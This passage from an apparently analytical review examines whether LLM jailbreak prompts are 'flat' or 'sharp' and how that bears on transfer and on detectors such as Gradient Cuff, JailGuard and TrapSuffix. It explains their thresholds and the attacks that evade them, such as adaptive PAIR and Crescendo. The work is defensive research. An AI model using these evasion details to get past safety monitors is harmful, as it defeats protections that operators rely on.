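| Idefics3 | 53% | 64% | 30% | 36% |

The new method transferred better in all six comparisons, by 2 to 11 percentage points. On a third set of requests, the gains were between 0.5 and 3 points. Claim 2 predicts these gains, but the method changes two things at once, and reducing fine detail could improve transfer without flattening the loss. The gains also don't show whether the flattest images transferred best, which would require a correlation across images.

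The closest result for text comes from *JailBound* (2026), which generated prompts on Qwen2.5-14B with two versions of a search. One aimed for high scores, and the other for states where the model's safety behaviour is highly sensitive. Prompts from the sensitivity search transferred better to each of seven smaller Llama and Qwen models, with an average success rate of 44.5% against 31.1%. This would be evidence against claim 2 if those prompts were also in sharper regions of the attack loss, because claim 2 predicts that such prompts transfer worse.

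The paper suggests that the most aggressively optimised prompts may have overfitted to the source model. That would fit the illustration above, in which a prompt gains margin from quirks that other models lack. But safety behaviour can be sensitive without the attack loss being sharp, simply because a state lies near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The two searches may also have produced prompts with different margins. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against claim 2 and no reason to assume that searching for flat text prompts would improve transfer.

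## Whether sharpness makes a jailbreak detectable

Claim 3 is partly true by definition, since a detector that measures steepness will flag steep prompts more often than flat ones. The open questions are whether harmless prompts are less steep than jailbreaks, and whether steepness adds any information beyond the fact that the model sometimes refuses the prompt. Gradient Cuff, the detector by Hu and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on both.

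### How Gradient Cuff works

For each prompt x, Gradient Cuff takes these steps:

1. It samples ten answers and calculates f(x), the share without a refusal phrase, which is the estimated refusal loss. If f(x) is below 0.5, it rejects the prompt.
2. Otherwise, it draws a random vector u, multiplies it by 0.02 and adds the result to the embedding of every token. It samples ten answers to this shifted prompt and calculates the share again. It repeats this for ten random vectors.
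3. It estimates the gradient as the average of uᵢ · [f(x + 0.02uᵢ) − f(x)] / 0.02 over the ten vectors.
4. It rejects the prompt if the length of this gradient exceeds a threshold t.

Hu and colleagues set t so that the two stages together rejected at most 5% of a set of harmless queries, and tested the result on 100 other harmless queries.

Checking a prompt that fails the first stage takes only ten queries to the model. A prompt that reaches the gradient stage takes 110, ten for the original and ten for each of ten shifted versions. Batching the queries reduces the delay, but a check on Vicuna still took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for an undefended answer.

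### What the gradient stage adds

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, requests in Base64 (an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits) and requests translated into other languages. These are average refusal rates with and without the gradient stage:

| Model | Detector | Harmless prompts refused | Attack prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | First stage only | 0.8% | 29.6% |
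| Vicuna | Both stages, 1% limit | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Vicuna | Both stages, 5% limit | 3.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 | First stage only | 1.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 2 | Both stages, 1% limit | 1.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 | Both stages, 5% limit | 2.2% | 88.3% |

The gradient stage therefore adds 45 percentage points to the refusal rate for attack prompts on Vicuna and 19 on Llama 2, while refusing few additional harmless prompts. The totals overstate the detector's effect because they also count prompts that pass both stages but are then refused by the model itself. Vicuna refused 23% of the attack prompts with no defence. With GPT-4 judging the answers in place of a list of refusal phrases, Gradient Cuff lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 13% on Vicuna and from 16% to 3% on Llama 2.

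On Vicuna, the two stages together refused 89% of GCG prompts, 69% of PAIR prompts and 57% of TAP prompts. These figures include refusals by the first stage and by the model itself, so the higher rate for GCG isn't enough to conclude that optimised prompts are sharper. The paper doesn't break down the gradient stage's refusals by attack.

The gradient stage must have caught readable prompts too. It raised the refusal rate on Vicuna by an average of 45 points, or 268 points summed over the six attacks. GCG and Base64 can account for at most 189 of these, since their final refusal rates were 89% and 100%. Refusal rates for the other four attacks, which all use readable text, must have risen by at least 79 points in total, or 20 each on average. For harmless prompts, the rise was under 3 points. Steepness around the prompt is therefore not limited to gibberish suffixes, although the paper's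 landscape plot and published gradient norms cover only GCG.

### A steep slope or a nearby boundary

A steep refusal loss may mean only that a prompt lies near the boundary between refusal and compliance. In the earlier sigmoid example, the compliance probability changes fastest at 0.5 and hardly at all near 1. The gradient stage tests only prompts whose compliance probability is about 0.5 or higher, so on such a curve it would mainly catch jailbreaks that barely work.

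The published norms allow a closer look at what the detector measures. The embeddings of both models have 4,096 entries, so a random vector u has a length of about √4096 = 64, and ten such vectors are almost perpendicular. If r is the typical (root-mean-square) change in f across the ten shifts, the estimated gradient has a length of roughly

64 · r / (0.02 · √10) ≈ 1,012 · r.

The paper's formula adds the ten terms without dividing by ten, but its reported norms fit an average. Since f cannot change by more than 1, the norm cannot go much above 1,012. The median for GCG prompts on Llama 2 is 1,013, which is about the maximum.

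Vicuna's threshold of 131 corresponds to a typical change of 13 percentage points in the share of answers without a refusal, and Llama 2's threshold of 429 corresponds to a change of 42 points. Llama 2's threshold is about three times Vicuna's even though Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so a threshold set on one model may be useless on another.

Sampling noise alone can produce such changes. Suppose the landscape is perfectly flat and the model complies with probability p at every point. With ten answers per point, two estimates of f typically differ by √(p(1 − p)/5), which gives these norms:

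| Compliance probability p | Typical norm on a flat landscape |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 136 |
| 0.7 | 207 |
| 0.5 | 226 |

On Vicuna, a jailbreak prompt that succeeds nine times in ten would often exceed the detector's threshold of 131 even if the loss around it were flat. Flagging it may still be sensible, because models rarely refuse harmless questions even once in ten attempts. But the detector would then be responding to the model's inconsistent refusals, and a stricter first stage would catch the same prompt without shifting any embeddings.

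Hu and colleagues did not compare the gradient stage with a stricter first stage that uses the same number of queries. But they found that, going from 10 to 40 queries, using the extra queries for more random directions raised detection by 13.7 percentage points, while using them for more answers per point raised it by only 2.6. The random shifts therefore seem to provide some information that extra answers do not.

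The norms for GCG prompts on Vicuna suggest a narrow peak of compliance with refusal on most sides, as claim 1 predicts for optimised prompts. Neither noise nor a nearby boundary easily explains them. If the landscape near a boundary were a tilted plane, a random shift would be as likely to raise compliance as to lower it. A prompt that always worked would then fail in only about half the directions, for a norm of at most about 716. The median for these GCG prompts is 876, which requires a change in at least eight of the ten directions.

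However, the paper does not say whether these norms exclude suffixes that failed even before the shifts. Such a suffix would also get a high norm if the shifts produced garbled answers with no refusal phrase. A plot of f for successful GCG and PAIR prompts with equal compliance probabilities would resolve this question.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

A detector based on steepness works only if attackers cannot easily find flat prompts. To test this, Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to evade Gradient Cuff. Whenever the detector blocked a prompt, adaptive PAIR and TAP received a refusal and kept revising. Adaptive GCG searched for suffixes that still worked after random shifts.

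| Attack | Vicuna, ordinary | Vicuna, adaptive | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 56.2% | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |

Adaptive GCG found flatter suffixes, lowering the median norm on Vicuna from 876 to 636, but this was still far above the threshold of 131. Robey and colleagues had also failed to find suffixes that withstand character edits. PAIR halved the detection rate on Vicuna only by trying again after each refusal. Some readable jailbreaks evidently pass the detector on that model, though this may be because they have a larger margin rather than a flatter landscape.

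### Comparing answers to altered prompts

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests sensitivity to changes in the text, without access to embeddings. It is based on the idea that any attack is less robust than a harmless prompt. Its detector makes eight altered versions of a prompt by inserting punctuation, inserting a mask string (mostly into the sentences with the most repeated words), or translating the prompt into another language and back.

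The detector then turns each of the model's eight answers into a vector, calculates the cosine similarity between every pair, and rescales each answer's eight similarities so that they add up to 1. It compares each pair of the resulting lists, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(k) · log[P(k)/Q(k)]. It flags the prompt if any divergence exceeds 0.02 or if the model refuses all eight versions.

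One unusual answer can be enough to flag a prompt, so this method roughly estimates worst-case sharpness, whereas SmoothLLM's majority vote reflects the effect of a typical edit. The worst case found tends to grow as more edited versions are sampled. Increasing the number of versions from 2 to 32 raised the share of text attacks detected from 66% to 100%. But overall accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 versions for most kinds of edit, because with more versions, more harmless prompts also produced an odd answer.

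On GPT-3.5, JailGuard caught 86% of 4,000 text attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half prompt injections, and flagged 14% of 6,000 harmless prompts. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues used 70% of the same data to choose the threshold and the mix of edits.

The jailbreaks, all confirmed to work, included PAIR and TAP prompts and more than 50 human-written templates, but no GCG suffixes. Many successful written jailbreaks are therefore sensitive enough to be detected by perturbation. Detection depends heavily on the kind of edit, because a role-play can be flat under typing errors but sharp under rewording. Inserting punctuation did poorly on long templates, while translation caught 90% of the template attacks but also led the detector to flag 21% of harmless prompts.

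Answers can also diverge for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. JailGuard flagged requests for creative suggestions, such as names for a chat group, because the model gives different names each time. Sending the model the unaltered prompt eight times would show how much of the divergence comes from the edits. The detector also missed some mild requests on the edge of what safety training covers, because the model answered them consistently, as it would a harmless question.

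### Detection without a landscape

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, it is

exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n).

Ordinary prose scores low and a random string scores high. A perplexity filter needs one pass through a model and involves no change to the prompt. Hu and colleagues compared such a filter with Gradient Cuff and with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. These are refusal rates on Vicuna:

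| Prompts | Gradient Cuff | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 89% | 100% | 73% |
| AutoDAN | 49% | 1% | 83% |
| PAIR | 69% | 24% | 73% |
| TAP | 57% | 18% | 88% |
| Base64 | 100% | 43% | 49% |
| Translated requests | 81% | 54% | 98% |
| Harmless | 3% | 6% | 4% |

The perplexity filter caught every GCG suffix. An optimised prompt can therefore be easy to detect because it is unreadable, whatever the shape of the loss around it. This is a problem for any study that attributes the difference in detection between GCG and written prompts to sharpness. Llama Guard 2, which only classifies the text, did better than Gradient Cuff on all four readable attacks. Gradient Cuff's clearest advantage over both Llama Guard 2 and the perplexity filter was on Base64.

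CurvaLID also uses the word "curvature", but for something else. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, define the curvature between two consecutive words with vectors u and v as

θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖),

where θ is the angle between the vectors. A prompt has high curvature if its words point in very different directions from one to the next. The calculation involves no loss and no target model, so it gives the same answer for a prompt whether or not any model complies with it. The two kinds of curvature even respond in opposite ways to a change of scale. Multiplying all the word vectors by 10 makes CurvaLID's curvature ten times as large, while the curvature of a loss over rescaled embeddings falls to a hundredth.

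CurvaLID takes its word vectors from a small network trained to tell four collections of harmless prompts apart. The detector combines curvature with an estimate of how many dimensions the prompts near a given prompt occupy. This local dimension averaged 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for harmless prompts. In its main test, the detector correctly classified all the attacks, including GCG suffixes and human-written role-plays, and 98.4% of the harmless prompts. However, Yung and colleagues drew training and test prompts from the same eight collections, so the classifier may partly have learned each collection's style. Versions trained without attacks were about 90% accurate.

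The probabilities of an answer's first few tokens can also help detect jailbreaks. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that a model usually has one or two likely first tokens after a harmless prompt, but more after a jailbreak. Their detector gives a classifier the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions. The greater uncertainty after a jailbreak fits the idea that many jailbreaks lie near the refusal boundary, where complying and refusing are both likely. It could also arise because the model has several likely ways to comply, in which case it would not be evidence about the boundary.

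Other detectors look at where a prompt lies in the model's internal activations. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, record the activation at the last token of the input in a range of layers. In each layer they find the nearest examples in a labelled collection of about 65,000 attacks and harmless inputs, and calculate the share that are attacks. If the average share across layers exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input before the model has generated anything. The researchers compared several detectors on the same text jailbreaks:

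| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99% | 33% |
| JailGuard | 12% | 8% |
| SALLIE, using Gemma-3 | 20% | 6% |
| SALLIE, using Phi-3.5 | 39% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 7% | 0% |

JailGuard caught more jailbreaks than either version of SALLIE, but it flagged more harmless texts and took about 13 seconds per input. SALLIE took less than a second on a 1,000-token text. GPT-4.1-mini, asked to classify the prompt directly, did better than all three. Sensitivity to perturbation is thus a usable signal for detecting readable jailbreaks, but Azov and colleagues' results give no reason to think it is the best one.

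### Gradients in long conversations

Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the gradient-based detector GradSafe on jailbreaks spread over several messages. GradSafe pairs the input with the opening of a compliant reply and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the model's weights. It then measures the angle between this gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The angle doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so GradSafe, unlike Gradient Cuff, measures which way the loss slopes in weight space and ignores how steep it is.

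One study scored 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with two sets of harmless conversations. It measured the probability that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With windows of three user messages, this probability was 0.98 against 183 conversations written by a language model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones. The threshold that best separated jailbreaks from the model-written conversations flagged 9% of those harmless conversations and 91% of the real ones.

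Real users role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and write in odd formats. A manual check also showed that some of the "harmless" conversations contained jailbreak templates, so the false positive rate may be high partly because some correct detections were counted as errors. Even so, the best setting, which scored each message separately, caught only 51% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 10%.

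The detector failed against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, it scored 0.50 with single messages. With three-message windows it scored 0.31, which means the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than real harmless conversations. No setting scored above 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B, even with reference gradients made for that model.

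These results do not test claim 3, because Sheta and Masoudi did not measure steepness or run Gradient Cuff. But the results do raise doubts about how reliable Gradient Cuff's threshold would be in practice. Hu and colleagues also chose their threshold on harmless prompts, which they took from real users after removing toxic and incomplete ones. A detector based on steepness could have the same rise in false positives if real traffic contained many prompts that the model sometimes refuses. Crescendo is a different problem, because no single message has to lie near the refusal boundary.

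### Changing the landscape that attackers search

A defender can also change the landscape itself. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune a model so that searches for adversarial suffixes either get stuck or end in suffixes that contain recognisable "trap" tokens. For each harmful request they take a random suffix S and make a copy S′ with trap tokens in it. The training then combines two aims:

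- The attack loss of S′ should be lower than that of S by at least a set margin, so that a search drifts towards the trap.
- The attack loss of S′ should still be high, so that the trap does not produce a jailbreak.

They report that the average success rate of suffix attacks fell below 0.01%, and that they could trace 87.9% of suffixes by their trap tokens. The defence adds no computation when the model answers.

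Du and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to attack suffixes to a rougher loss landscape with misleading low points. But training also raises the attack loss of ordinary suffixes, because it raises the loss of trap suffixes and keeps ordinary suffixes a set margin above them. If the loss of a trap suffix rises to 5 and the margin is 1, the loss of an ordinary suffix must be at least 6, so the compliant answer has a chance of about 0.2% or less. The model may therefore resist suffixes largely because it refuses more firmly everywhere, as with other safety training. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned only to raise the attack loss would separate the effect of firmer refusal from that of the rougher landscape.

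The method also shows that a landscape can be hard to search without making the resulting prompts sharp. The defender recognises a suffix by its tokens, so it does not need to perturb the suffix. A trap can only steer a search that uses the defended model, so it does not affect the search for a suffix made on a different model and then transferred, although the higher attack loss might still stop that suffix from working.

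### From transfer to undetectability

Claims 2 and 3 together suggest an argument: this jailbreak transfers, so it is flat, so perturbation will not reveal it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The jailbreak transfers to other models.
2. Jailbreaks that transfer are flat on their source model.
3. A prompt that is flat on the source is also flat on the defender's model, for the loss and the kind of change that the defender tests.
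4. A perturbation detector does not flag flat prompts.

Inferring that a jailbreak is flat because it transfers reverses claim 2, that flat jailbreaks transfer better. Suppose 20% of suffixes are flat, and 60% of flat suffixes and 30% of sharp ones transfer. Then, of every 100 suffixes, 12 flat ones and 24 sharp ones transfer, so two thirds of the suffixes that transfer are sharp even though flatness doubles the chance of transfer. In the earlier margin model, prompts can also differ in transfer without differing in curvature.

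A jailbreak's sharpness on the source model is also an unreliable guide to how it will respond to edits on the defender's model. An attacker may have measured a low slope in the attack loss over embeddings on Vicuna, while the defender changes characters and counts refusals on another model. As in the earlier example of firmer and weaker models, a jailbreak that works by a comfortable margin on a weak source may only just work on a firmer target, where small edits would break it.

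The last premise can also fail, because a detector can flag a prompt for reasons other than sharpness. Gradient Cuff can flag a prompt on a perfectly flat surface if the model sometimes refuses it, and JailGuard can flag a prompt because the model's answers to it naturally vary.

Some suffixes transfer between models but still stop working when the prompt is edited. Robey and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on GPT-3.5, whose parameters are not public, so the suffixes had to come from another model. SmoothLLM, which perturbs the prompt, cut their success rate from 34% to 1%.

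Hu and colleagues found a similar case in newer models. Qwen2-7B failed to refuse 24% of GCG prompts made on Vicuna, and Gradient Cuff reduced this to 3%. On Gemma-7B, it reduced the rate only from 11% to 9%, so it missed most of the few suffixes that got through. These numbers are small, and they count any response without a refusal phrase as a success, which is a loose measure. Still, Gradient Cuff detected most of the transferred suffixes that worked on Qwen2, and the perplexity filter caught nearly all the suffixes on both models.

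### Transfer as a warning sign

Transfer can make a jailbreak easier to detect. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam et al., 2026) describes a safeguard that sends each prompt to small "draft" models before it reaches the main model. Llama Guard 2 then checks the prompt together with the draft answers to determine whether to block it. If a jailbreak made for the large model also works on the small ones, their unsafe answers reveal the attack.

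A jailbreak prompt is easier to detect the more reliably it works on the draft models. If a draft model gives an unsafe answer with probability 0.1, ten independent drafts include at least one unsafe answer 65% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, they almost always do. Transfer to the draft models should also be relatively easy, because small models tend to refuse less firmly.

Cai and colleagues used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to make 30,000 prompts against three large models, then tried them on six small models with 125 million to about 1 billion parameters. For GCG and AutoDAN, the safeguard reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, and by 17% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's answer. Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98% in all three cases. The gains varied widely, with standard deviations of 33% and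 45%, so the safeguard probably did worse than the alternatives in some settings.

Jailbreak transfer may not explain the gains. Some of the draft models have had little or no safety training and might give an unsafe answer to the plain request. Their drafts would then reveal a harmful request whether or not the jailbreak had transferred. Sending the same requests to the draft models without a jailbreak would show how much transfer contributes.

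Either way, a flat prompt that works on many models could pass a perturbation test and fail this one. To pass both, an attacker would need a prompt that withstands edits on the large model but does not work on the small ones. If claim 2 is right and flatness helps prompts transfer, making a prompt flatter to pass the perturbation test would also make it more likely to produce an unsafe draft and fail this one.
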